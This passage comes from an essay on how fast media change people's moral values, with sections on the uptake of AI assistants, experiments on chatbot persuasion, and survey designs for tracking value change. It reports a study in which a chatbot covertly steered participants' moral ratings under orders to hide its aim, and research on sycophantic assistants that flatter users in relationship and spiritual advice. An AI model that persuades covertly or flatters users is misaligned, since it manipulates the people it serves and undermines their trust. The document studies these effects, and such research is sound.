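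Some of this speed-up comes from the choice of starting dates. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, although it largely upgraded networks that people already used. They date the internet from 1983, but counting from 1969, when its predecessor ARPANET began operating, would make its average lag about 20 years. That is still much less than the telephone's 51, so most of the fall since the telephone looks real.

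Their sample does not include print, radio or television, and American figures for radio and television do not fit a steady acceleration. *The Internet as Hyperbole* counts from the start of public broadcasting in 1920, of mass television sales in 1945 and of commercial internet access in 1989. Ten years after those dates, radio had 56 million American users, television 80 million and the internet 79 million. Because the population had grown, the internet had reached only about 28 percent of Americans, while radio and television had each reached nearly half. Only the telephone was much slower, taking about 43 years to reach 50 million users. These counts treat everyone in a household as a user, which probably inflates the figures for the internet and the telephone most. The paper also examines a popular claim from the late 1990s that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television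 13 and the internet 4. It traces these numbers to a 1997 Morgan Stanley report whose graph conflicts with other records.

Generative AI, which includes AI assistants, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 39.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached 20 percent three years after their mass introduction. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts the share using generative AI at 54.6 percent a year later, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) gives 62 percent for May 2026. Television had reached about a tenth of Americans after five years, but a family had to buy a television,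 while most people could open an AI assistant on a phone or computer they already owned.

Adopting a technology is also different from using it heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. Fink and colleagues found the same for older technologies, though not for recent mobile networks. Only about a quarter of American users of generative AI use it every day, or roughly 15 percent of all those surveyed.

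Even daily use of a medium would show only that people are exposed to it. The villagers of the Palatinate were fully exposed to Lutheran preaching in 1556, but few of them could tell it from Catholic preaching.

### Which lags can appear in the table

The cases in the table were found by starting with famous moral changes and looking back for a medium. The table therefore omits the telegraph and the telephone, which people seldom credit with a moral upheaval. If it included the American telephone network of 1878, that lag would be 148 years and still growing. Adding such media would make the typical lag longer and the trend much less clear.

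Historians can observe only lags no longer than a medium's age, so newer media can seem to have shorter lags. Suppose that every medium leads to many moral changes, with lags spread evenly between 0 and 100 years. A historian in 2026 would find an average lag of 50 years for print. Americans have been able to buy televisions in large numbers only since 1945, so the historian would see only television's lags of up to 81 years, which average about 40. The average would be about 18 years for the internet and 2 years for AI assistants, even though the true average was 50 years for every medium.

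The commercial internet is now 37 years old. Print was that age in 1492, 25 years before Luther's theses, and an observer then could reasonably have concluded that print mostly helped the Church.

Old dates are also too coarse to show fast changes. In 427 BCE the Athenian assembly voted to kill the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and reversed its decision the next day. We know this only because a historian happened to record it. The Seshat databank uses steps of a century, which are too long to show such a reversal. Researchers can track modern opinion week by week, so they find quick changes, including many that soon fade.

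Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, measured a similar effect in 573 rates of change for objects such as arrowheads, pots and houses. The shorter the interval between two measurements, the faster the objects seemed to change. The typical change was about 2 percent over one year but only about 42 percent over a thousand years, so the yearly rate looked some sixty times faster over the shorter interval. One reason is that changes in opposite directions cancel out over long periods. Perreault concluded that this effect partly explains why recent culture seems to change faster. He did not study morals, but opinions also move back and forth, so the same problem probably affects them.

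### The same end point for every medium

A fairer comparison uses the same start and end points for every medium. The table below measures each lag from when people first heard the message, not from when the medium was invented.

| End point | Before print | Print | Radio, television and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurable response | No close dates | 6 years at most (first town reforms, 1523) | 5 weeks to 2 years in most cases |
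| Official adoption | 34 years (Hussites), 200 (Buddhism), about 350 (Confucianism) | 38 years (Peace of Augsburg) | No clear case |
| Most people hold the new value | Unknown | 36 to over 130 years (Reformation) | 43 years (same-sex relationships, United States) |

The Hussite figure runs from 1402, when Jan Hus began preaching at Prague's Bethlehem Chapel, to the 1436 agreement that let lay people receive the wine at communion. The Confucian figure runs from Confucius's teaching, around 500 BCE, to about 136 BCE, when the Han emperor Wu gave Confucian learning official standing, more than a century before it became the dominant ideology. The American figure runs from the Stonewall riots of 1969 to about 2012, when support for same-sex marriage passed 50 percent. It would be only 20 years if counted from Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign.

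The evidence for shorter lags is strongest for first responses, which seem to have once taken a few years and now take months or weeks. Even this change may partly reflect better records. According to the historian Ada Palmer (2023), Luther's theses were in print in London seventeen days after he released them, so some readers may have responded within weeks without leaving a record.

The time to official adoption shows no clear trend. Without the printing press, the Hussites won their concession in about the time the Lutherans took to win legal standing with it, though the Lutherans won far more and kept it. The times it took most people to change their values also overlap. The American figure falls at the fast end of the Reformation's range, but no new medium explains when American attitudes changed, and support has slipped since 2022. The evidence suggests that people now react to a message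 faster, but gives little reason to think that they form settled convictions faster.

### Whether conviction could speed up too

A better argument for acceleration than the popular one is that AI could plausibly remove the wait for a new message. Much of print's long lag came before Luther's message existed, and much of German radio's came before the Nazis controlled the stations. Earlier media copied messages quickly, but people still had to write them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that AI systems could also generate and test new messages, including "more absolutist moral frameworks", far faster than people can. Societies would then have less time to learn which ideas are harmful. But Luther also needed a protector and an audience that already resented the Church, and a faster supply of messages would not by itself provide either.

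*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 is compressed into ten years, including its moral and political changes, such as feminism, decolonisation and animal rights. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. For a value to spread from 20 to 80 percent of adults in ten years, support for it would have to rise by six percentage points a year, more than three times as fast as American support for same-sex marriage rose. Younger people replace only about a sixth of adults over ten years, so nearly all of that rise would have to come from adults changing their minds.

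Using surveys from eighty countries between 1981 and 2014, Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart (2017) conclude in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* that basic values normally change at the pace of generational replacement, but that views on gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality have changed faster. Once enough people had changed their views, the pressure to conform, which had held the change back, began to push it forward. They estimate that 40 to 50 years passed between Western societies becoming prosperous and secure after the Second World War and related changes such as legal same-sex marriage. A medium that quickly changes what people think their neighbours accept, as radio did in Rwanda, might bring such a tipping point closer, but the decades before it are still part of the lag.

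Tastes now change faster. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) reports that the pace of change behind the charts at least doubled over recent decades, particularly after the rise of the internet. But a person risks almost nothing by changing their favourite album, while someone who changes a moral view can lose friends or a place in a church.

The board game Go offers a rare record of how people respond to a machine that plays better than they do. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), Bret Beheim analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. Opening moves changed faster after the arrival of the internet and of AI programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But the disruption from AI was modest and short-lived, even though professionals had good reason to copy a stronger player.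 In contrast, a single criticism from the master Go Seigen in 1996 drove one popular move out of professional play.

Beheim suggests that human and AI play had converged. If so, the effect was small because the programs largely agreed with the players, not because the players resisted them. He also measured variety mainly in the first two moves, where there was little room for surprise. Unlike a game of Go, moral advice has no final score to show whether it was good, so people have less reason to adopt it quickly, but also less chance of finding out that it was bad.

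## AI assistants and people's values, 2022 to 2026

People ask AI assistants for moral advice, and the number who could do so has grown quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users. *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Facebook took six years to reach that number. That is correct counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, but it took more than eight years from its launch in 2004. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and about 1.2 billion by December, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

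Counts of weekly users include people who used an assistant only once that week, so surveys are a better guide to habits. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support, as did one in five adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never used a chatbot. If assistants affect values, they mostly affect younger people, who will make up most of the adult population in thirty years. But heavy use does not imply trust, since adults under 30 were also more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society.

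Requests for moral advice are harder to count. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude at random from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. An automatic classifier marked roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, as requests for guidance on what the user should do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76 percent of those requests. The rest covered five topics, including ethics and spirituality, so fewer than 1.5 percent of all conversations were mainly about either. This figure understates the moral content, because a classifier would probably label as careers a moral question such as whether to take a job far from an ailing parent.

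The share of conversations also does not show what share of people ask for personal advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 percent of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12 percent said they never did. But about 43 percent of the participants used chatbots several times a day, compared with 16 percent of adults in the Pew survey, so the share of adults who regularly ask for personal advice is probably well below 45 percent.

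*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses discussions in which some people described using chatbots to think through ethical dilemmas and interpret religious texts, sometimes because they had nobody else to ask. Others doubted that AI should play any part in shaping moral or religious beliefs.

### Values that a company writes down

An AI assistant writes a new answer to each question, and usually only the person who asked reads it. Luther's Catholic opponents could buy his pamphlets and reply to them page by page, but a priest whose parishioner has asked ChatGPT about divorce does not know what it wrote.

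Companies that make AI assistants also write down the values they want the assistants to follow. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because a system that talks with so many people could affect society far more than one person with the same opinions. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, meaning that, within limits set by OpenAI, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it.

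Both companies therefore aim to leave most moral choices to the user, which is itself a moral position. Someone who believes that scripture or their elders should decide whom they marry might think an assistant that keeps asking what they themselves want is biased toward individual choice.

Models do not always behave as a company's documents intend. In the conversations about personal guidance, Anthropic's researchers looked for sycophancy, meaning that Claude agreed with or praised people when it should have challenged them. They found it in 9 percent of these conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against an answer, twice as high as when they did not. Another version of Claude graded the conversations, so the figures are approximate. But the rates were highest for relationships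 and spirituality, where people often want moral support for something they have already decided.

Anthropic then tried to change this behaviour. Its researchers invented relationship problems based on the ways users push back and had the model write two answers to each. A separate copy of Claude graded how well each answer followed the constitution. The researchers tested the new model by having it continue real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship conversations about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and less often on other topics too. Anthropic cautions that many things change between versions, so the new training may not fully explain the improvement.

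Whatever the cause, the advice on quarrels with a partner changed noticeably from one version to the next. A publisher could not have changed a flattering book already on its readers' shelves, and the owner of a radio station could change its message only by changing what presenters said on air. An AI company can change the tone of millions of private conversations with one release, and users may not notice. This also makes it harder to define the lag between a new medium and a change in values. Counting from November 2022 treats a series of models that behave differently as a single medium, while counting from each release means starting again every few months, long before any slow effect could appear.

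### A chatbot that pushed ratings towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* provides the most direct evidence that a conversation with AI can change a moral judgement. Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong recruited 53 young adults, aged about 23 on average. They described eight wrongful acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again.

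The chatbot discussed four of the acts and tried to shift the participant's ratings of them, under instructions never to reveal this aim. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

The participant's first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. If the participant had rated an act above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure on the person who did it. If the rating was below 5, it brought up harms and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

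The table gives the average ratings. Only 26 returning participants had rated any of the four discussed acts low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter rating.

| Conversation | Participants | First rating | After five minutes | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
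| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved about 1.25 points towards strictness and 0.5 towards leniency. The change after the first session was too small to distinguish from chance, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks. They also point out that when people conform to other people's opinions, the effect usually fades within about three days.

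Regression to the mean makes the two-week result less certain. Someone whose settled view of an act is 7 may rate it 8 one day and 6 the next. If researchers select the ratings of 8 and ask the same people again later, the average will fall towards 7 without any persuasion. In this experiment the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the direction they would have drifted anyway. The steady average for the neutral chats does not rule out regression to the mean, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up roughly cancel.

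Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the acts in the neutral chats into those with high and low first ratings. Five minutes later, neither set had moved, but the ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about had. The immediate effect therefore looks real, although people could probably remember the number they had just given, which would hide some drift. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral chats fell, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered barely changed. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between these two groups of ratings had narrowed, so some of the two-week shift would have happened without any argument. They tested the first five minutes and the following two weeks separately. Comparing the change from the first rating to the last would show more clearly how much of the chatbot's effect survived.

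The design also makes it hard to separate persuasion from reflection. Talking about an act for five minutes may lead people to moderate an extreme view whatever the chatbot says, and the people who talked about cats did not spend that time thinking about the act. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle, reflection and persuasion would have moved people's views in the same direction. An experiment in which the chatbot sometimes argued for a harsher view of acts that people already condemned would help separate the two.

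The effect sizes (Cohen's d) look very large. They range from 0.7 to above 2, and Cohen counted 0.8 as large. One reason is that each group contained only ratings from one side of the scale, so ratings within it varied little and even a modest change produced a large d. Another is that an earlier group of volunteers had felt only moderately confident about the acts, and views on such acts are probably easier to change than views on murder or slavery. Participants hardly changed how much punishment they thought the wrongdoers deserved, except that those the chatbot had pushed towards strictness favoured more punishment two weeks later.

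### Neutral thinking partners

Unlike ordinary assistants, the Hong Kong chatbot was instructed to persuade. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested 200 American adults with assistants that were supposed to be neutral. One quarter of the participants talked with ChatGPT, one quarter with Claude and one quarter with Gemini, for up to ten minutes. All three models had instructions to help the person think and never recommend an action, with no mention of values. The remaining quarter read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the problem.

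Each participant gave advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where one's partner wanted to live. Participants used AI only for the second dilemma. After each dilemma, they read short descriptions of people with particular goals and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person resembled them. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for personal focus, the weight someone gives to their own freedom and success compared with tradition, security and concern for others.

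After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the people who only read (effect sizes of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). These differences had shrunk almost to zero after the third dilemma, which participants worked through without AI in about six minutes.

Nearly all of the rise came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. Participants reported caring about others nearly as much, but this concern fell relative to their other answers because they gave slightly higher ratings overall. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the change reflects the individualistic, Western outlook that earlier researchers had measured in commercial models. This explanation is plausible but untested. The live assistants could also raise considerations that the fixed text lacked, and participants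 who talked with one spent nearly four minutes longer on the task. Thinking longer might make almost anyone notice what they would give up by staying for a partner's sake.

Participants' values moved in a similar direction, but their written advice was no more similar to other people's than in the comparison group. Each person's advice reused words and ideas from their own conversation. Their ratings of the assistant did not predict how far their values moved. In the Hong Kong experiment too, people found the persuasive chatbot about as convincing as the one that had chatted about pets, so their impressions gave little sign of its influence.

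The two experiments seem to conflict over how long AI's influence lasts because they measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts each time, so participants could remember an argument or a rating about a particular manager. They found a change that lasted for two weeks but concerned only the acts people had discussed. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities after a new problem and found a general change that lasted for minutes.

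A shift in values that lasts only a few minutes after a conversation with an AI assistant could still matter if the person is making a decision at the time. Someone who accepts a job in another city during those minutes will still be living there long after their priorities have returned to normal. They may also come to prefer the values that justify the move. Rahman and colleagues could not test this because they asked participants to advise strangers.

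### Biased writing, politics and flattery

Most other experiments on persuasion by AI concern opinions or factual beliefs. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote a short text with a biased AI assistant later reported views that leaned toward the assistant's. In 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues confirmed this effect for several social issues. Most of their participants did not notice the bias, and warning people about it did not protect them. The assistant's suggestions also shifted attitudes more when people received them while writing than when they read them as a fixed text. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that conversation had an effect that reading did not.

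Some of the largest studies test political persuasion. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in debates on 30 political issues when it had personal information about the people it debated. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 models. More than a third of the immediate change in opinion remained after a month. Training or instructing models to persuade increased their effect far more than giving them personal information did, and the more persuasive models also made more false claims. Tailoring may therefore explain less of AI's persuasive power than Teng and colleagues suggested when they used it to explain why the effect they found lasted.

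These results come closer to value change than a vote would, but a view on a tax or a pipeline is usually an opinion rather than a moral value. As in Hitler's unopposed radio campaign of 1933, the participants heard only one side during the experiment. Outside the laboratory, people talk with assistants from several companies and with friends and opponents.

Flattery concerns moral judgement more directly because it affects how people judge themselves. Myra Cheng and colleagues compared AI advice with advice from ordinary people and found that the AI endorsed users' actions much more often. In experiments about personal conflicts, participants who received flattering answers became more certain they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied mainly on users' approval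 would therefore have a reason to keep the flattery. A printer in the 1520s had a similar incentive to print whatever sold, but his customers knew that they were all reading the same text.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study that followed users of personalised models over time, reviews evidence on whether people act on advice from AI. In a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, many participants reported following an AI's suggestions after a 20-minute conversation about health, careers or relationships. But when Ethan Landes and colleagues varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for moral advice, participants seldom adopted advice backed by bad reasons. They were evidently weighing the reasons, at least when the faults were easy to see.

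People's reports that they followed advice are weaker evidence than their behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compares advice from AI with advice from people on a choice about money and charity. The human and AI advisers suggested similar sums but differed in how often they gave reasons. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed what they did when real money was at stake. In Paluck's radio experiment in Rwanda, by contrast, listeners changed how they behaved while their personal beliefs stayed much the same. One possible reason for the difference is that Rwandan listeners heard the programme together and learned what their neighbours accepted, whereas people talking privately with a chatbot don't learn this.

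### When models learn from people who learned from models

Assistants also differ from earlier media in that companies train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. If those people have taken ideas from an earlier model, the new model learns those ideas from them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could entrench existing beliefs until alternatives disappear.

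In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, everyone makes a slightly inaccurate measurement and tells an AI what they now believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person then adjusts their own belief towards the AI's, treating it as independent evidence. But the AI's belief already includes what that person said in the previous round, so people unknowingly count their own opinion again.

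This loop harms the group when n × a × b is greater than 1, where n is the number of users, a is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and b is the weight each user gives to the AI's belief. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, if each user starts with one unit of confidence, the AI collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each user takes back 20 × 0.2 = 4. The next round turns those 4 units into 16. With both weights at 0.05, one unit shrinks to a quarter after one round and soon to almost nothing.

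Each round adds the same amount of real evidence, while the borrowed confidence multiplies. Above the threshold, chance errors in the early measurements therefore outweigh everything people learn later. In simulations, the group settled on a wrong answer every time at 1.1, just above the threshold, and found the right one at 0.9.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Under the same formula, a billion users would cross it with almost no trust, so the formula cannot forecast what real populations will do. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data would counteract the loop. The users in their model also never talk to one another. Moral questions may have no correct answer, so the part of the result that applies to values is that people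 would converge and become more certain without learning anything.

They also simulated the loop in text. One hundred copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played a trusted authority that summarised their views. In one case, opinions that began in two opposing camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. This shows the mechanism can work in language. However, the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority, and a real person who disliked the summary might ignore it.

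The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that users agreed to share. After some releases of new GPT versions, the variety of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts, though in some cases it rose instead. A new version can also attract different users or lead people to do different work with it, such as more programming, and either could narrow the range of ideas without changing anybody's beliefs. Variety of ideas is also a loose proxy for values.

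The loop would tend to slow moral change because it feeds people's existing views back to them, while a company that revises its document could change what its assistant encourages within months. Company training might also break the loop, or cause it to spread the company's views as if users had reached them on their own. Each turn of the loop requires a new model, so there have been only a few turns in four years.

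### Repeated use and missing comparisons

Nobody has yet run an experiment of this kind on the same people for a year. Someone who consults an assistant every day might shift a little each time and then return to normal, as in the study of thinking partners, or might keep a small part of each shift. Rahman and colleagues mention a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others, whose effect was still detectable four weeks later. A short session can therefore have a lasting effect on reported values, though this exercise promoted a particular value on purpose.

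As with Facebook, the experiments could easily miss a small lasting effect. Suppose half of all adults use assistants, and each year that use leads one extra user in a hundred to change a moral view permanently, always in the same direction. Public opinion would move by half a percentage point a year, faster than the average of 0.34 points that Rosenfeld found across hundreds of American attitudes. Yet an experiment with 50 people in each group would have almost no chance of detecting the effect.

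Like the Facebook studies, both experiments on moral judgement and values tested only adults. A child who was eight when ChatGPT appeared will reach adulthood in 2032. Researchers will then be able to compare people who grew up using assistants with people who did not, if enough families, schools or countries kept assistants away from children.

Experiments also seldom include the adviser whom an assistant replaces. Anthropic found that 22 percent of people seeking guidance mentioned having turned to other sources of support, including family, friends and professionals, but it could not tell whom users would have asked without Claude. A grandmother or a priest may influence someone's values much more than a chatbot does. If so, switching to an assistant could make a person's values more stable while weakening the influence of the family or the church on the next generation.

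## How to monitor changes in people's values

Researchers could still record what users and non-users of AI assistants believe and follow both groups for years, because about half of American adults did not use a chatbot in February 2026. Television, in contrast, had reached almost every American home before George Gerbner's team began asking viewers about their beliefs, so nobody could say what the same people would have thought without it.

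### A separate measure for each stage

Earlier media often changed what people did, or what they thought their neighbours accepted, without changing what they believed was right. Researchers who combined all three into one score could mistake a temporary change in behaviour for a change in moral belief. The table therefore lists the stages separately, with timings that are rough guesses based on the record of print, radio and television.

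| Stage | What to measure | How soon it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which assistant a person uses, how often, and how often for personal or moral advice | Days |
| Perceived norms | What the person thinks friends and neighbours accept | Weeks to a year |
| Behaviour | Records of moves, marriages, divorces, births and donations | Weeks to several years |
| Personal conviction | The person's own judgement, repeated months later and on new cases | Years |
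| Conviction among the young | The same questions, in a separate sample of people under about 25 | Years, and decades for the whole population |

To track views on whether it is wrong to move far away from an ill parent, for example, researchers would ask people whether they had discussed such a decision with an assistant, whether their friends would disapprove of moving, and whether they thought it wrong themselves. Address records would show who moved. If a woman now thinks her friends would not mind, but would still be ashamed to go, only her view of the norm has changed.

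Conviction needs the most careful questions. A survey should ask people again several months later and have them judge a related case, such as leaving a disabled brother, because a value ought to carry over. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found faded within minutes, so a questionnaire should also record when the person last used an assistant. Some experiments already follow people for a few weeks. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested 124 people a week before they discussed moral dilemmas with an AI, immediately afterward, and again two weeks later. Monitoring would need the same sequence of tests over years.

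Researchers should survey young people separately because a survey of the whole population includes too few of them. They should ask young people whom they last consulted about a moral problem, since an assistant may be replacing a parent, a teacher or a priest. Researchers should also keep surveying adults, because television's effect on births in Brazil was clearest among women aged 25 to 44.

Researchers also need a record of what the assistants tell people. Gerbner could record what television showed, but no library keeps private conversations with an AI. Asking every new model the same few hundred moral questions would be a rough substitute.

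### Release dates in place of transmitters

Radio studies relied on maps of reception. Maps are less useful for studying AI assistants because the assistants work almost anywhere with an internet connection, but companies replace their models every few months on known dates. Researchers could survey part of a panel every week and check whether heavy users' answers changed after a release while non-users' answers did not. The new model would have to give noticeably different advice. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, flattered people about their relationships half as often as its predecessor.

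*Large Language Lovers* (2026) compared a Reddit forum for people with AI partners before and after the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and separated an immediate jump in mood and topics from a change in the later trend. Because it covered only one forum, it cannot rule out the effects of other events in the same week. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) compared posts on another forum with a calendar of releases, which lists more than a dozen new models, features and updates between October 2024 and March 2025. Having so many releases close together makes it hard to attribute a shift in opinion to one of them.

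He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran into two further problems in a workplace study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a software company through three model releases and found no clear extra gain in output for AI users after any of them. The company's records did not show which model a developer was using, so a release date gave only the earliest month in which anyone could have used the new model. Non-users also became too rare for precise estimates. A study of values would face the same shortage, so there is good reason to recruit non-users now.

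Staggered releases allow better comparisons. Change.org, a petition website, gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares trends across these countries. Eleven weeks might be long enough to see a change in perceived norms, but probably not in conviction. An AI company could allow a stronger comparison by giving a new model to randomly chosen users first while independent researchers survey both groups. Researchers should also repeat every analysis on dates when nothing was released, since this kind of test undermined the claim about *16 and Pregnant*.

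### How many people the surveys need

Suppose that heavy and light users start level and move apart by 0.02 standard deviations a year. That is about three times the average pace at which Philipp Lersch found adults changing in long-running panels. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

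n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the gap in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The top line comes to about 15.7. After one year d is 0.02, so each group needs about 39,200 people. After five years d is 0.1, and about 1,570 are enough. A gap five times as large needs a sample 25 times smaller.

The groups differ from the start, because heavy users are younger and differ in other ways. Researchers must therefore measure how much the gap has grown since a baseline survey. If they question new people each time, chance errors from both surveys add up and the required number of people doubles. If they follow the same people, many of those errors cancel out, and the required number is instead multiplied by 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. With r at 0.7, the multiplier is 0.6, so the study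 needs 40 percent fewer people than in the simple calculation.

| Years after baseline | Gap (d) | People per group if groups start level | New people each time | Same people each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 39,200 | 78,500 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 9,800 | 19,600 | 5,900 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 940 |

The last column underestimates how many people a study needs over longer periods. People's answers usually correlate less strongly after five years than after one, and at a correlation of 0.5, following the same people requires as many participants as the simple calculation gives. People also drop out. If a tenth of the remaining panel left each year, 59 percent would be left after five years, so researchers would have to recruit about 1,600 people per group to finish with 940.

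Asking many questions also raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty unrelated questions and a 5 percent significance level, researchers should expect one false alarm on average even if nothing has changed. They could choose a few main questions in advance or use a stricter level. At 0.5 percent, which suits ten questions, they would need about 70 percent more people to detect a real change as reliably.

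Even a large panel could give misleading results if heavy users of AI assistants were already changing their values faster for other reasons, as younger people often do. Researchers should compare heavy and light users of the same age, and survey them at least twice before a major release to see whether their values were already diverging. Five years is a realistic minimum for the study, since earlier media give little reason to think that convictions now form faster.

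### What existing surveys can do

The European University Institute's guide to the largest survey of values, *World Values Survey*, lists seven waves in over 90 countries since 1981. An eighth began in January 2024, with interviews planned until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey*. The waves have started about six years apart on average, so the next may not begin until around 2030. Use of AI grew quickly during the eighth wave, so a country surveyed in 2024 has a baseline from earlier in the spread of AI than one surveyed in 2026.

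The General Social Survey runs more often. The US National Science Foundation planned a single award to support rounds in 2026 and 2028, and the grant description on HigherGov lists a target of 4,000 completed questionnaires per round. A sample of that size, split equally between heavy and light users, could be used to reliably detect a gap of about 0.09 standard deviations. In the example above, a gap that large would take between four and five years to develop.

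The 2026 round also asks people to answer online first, following experiments with web questionnaires in 2022 and 2024. People may answer moral questions more frankly on a screen than with an interviewer. NORC, which runs the survey, advises users of the data to consider how changes in method affect the estimates. This change coincides with the spread of AI, but the experiments should help researchers separate the effects of the two. The cheapest improvement would be to ask about AI use and question the 2026 respondents again in 2028.

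Measures of exposure to AI are improving faster. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes a 2026 poll of AI awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries. No standard global data on these topics existed before. OpenAI regularly publishes figures, called Signals, on how ChatGPT use varies by region, age group and type of task. Neither source covers moral values. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, the questionnaire for the last of six surveys of the same people, asks non-users why they still don't use AI. It concerns perceptions of AI, but a panel like this could easily include a few moral questions.

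### Text and answers that AI helped to write

Counting moral words in millions of books worked for the years before 2000, when people wrote all of them. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) suggests why the method will be harder to use from now on. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on about one in four web pages that software could collect in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 0.2 points a year before February 2023. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a detector classed 5.2 percent of recent articles as AI-generated and another 3.9 percent as mixed.

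People can hold a belief long before anyone writes it down, so written records have made old beliefs look younger than they were. AI text could make a belief look more common than it is, because it can repeat a moral claim that nobody involved in producing it holds. Researchers would do better to treat text from before 2023 as a baseline and use speech for later years. However, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports that words AI models overuse have become more common in unscripted spoken English, though AI may only have sped up a change that was already happening. Word choice is also a poor guide to values, so recorded interviews in which people explain a moral judgement in their own words would be more useful.

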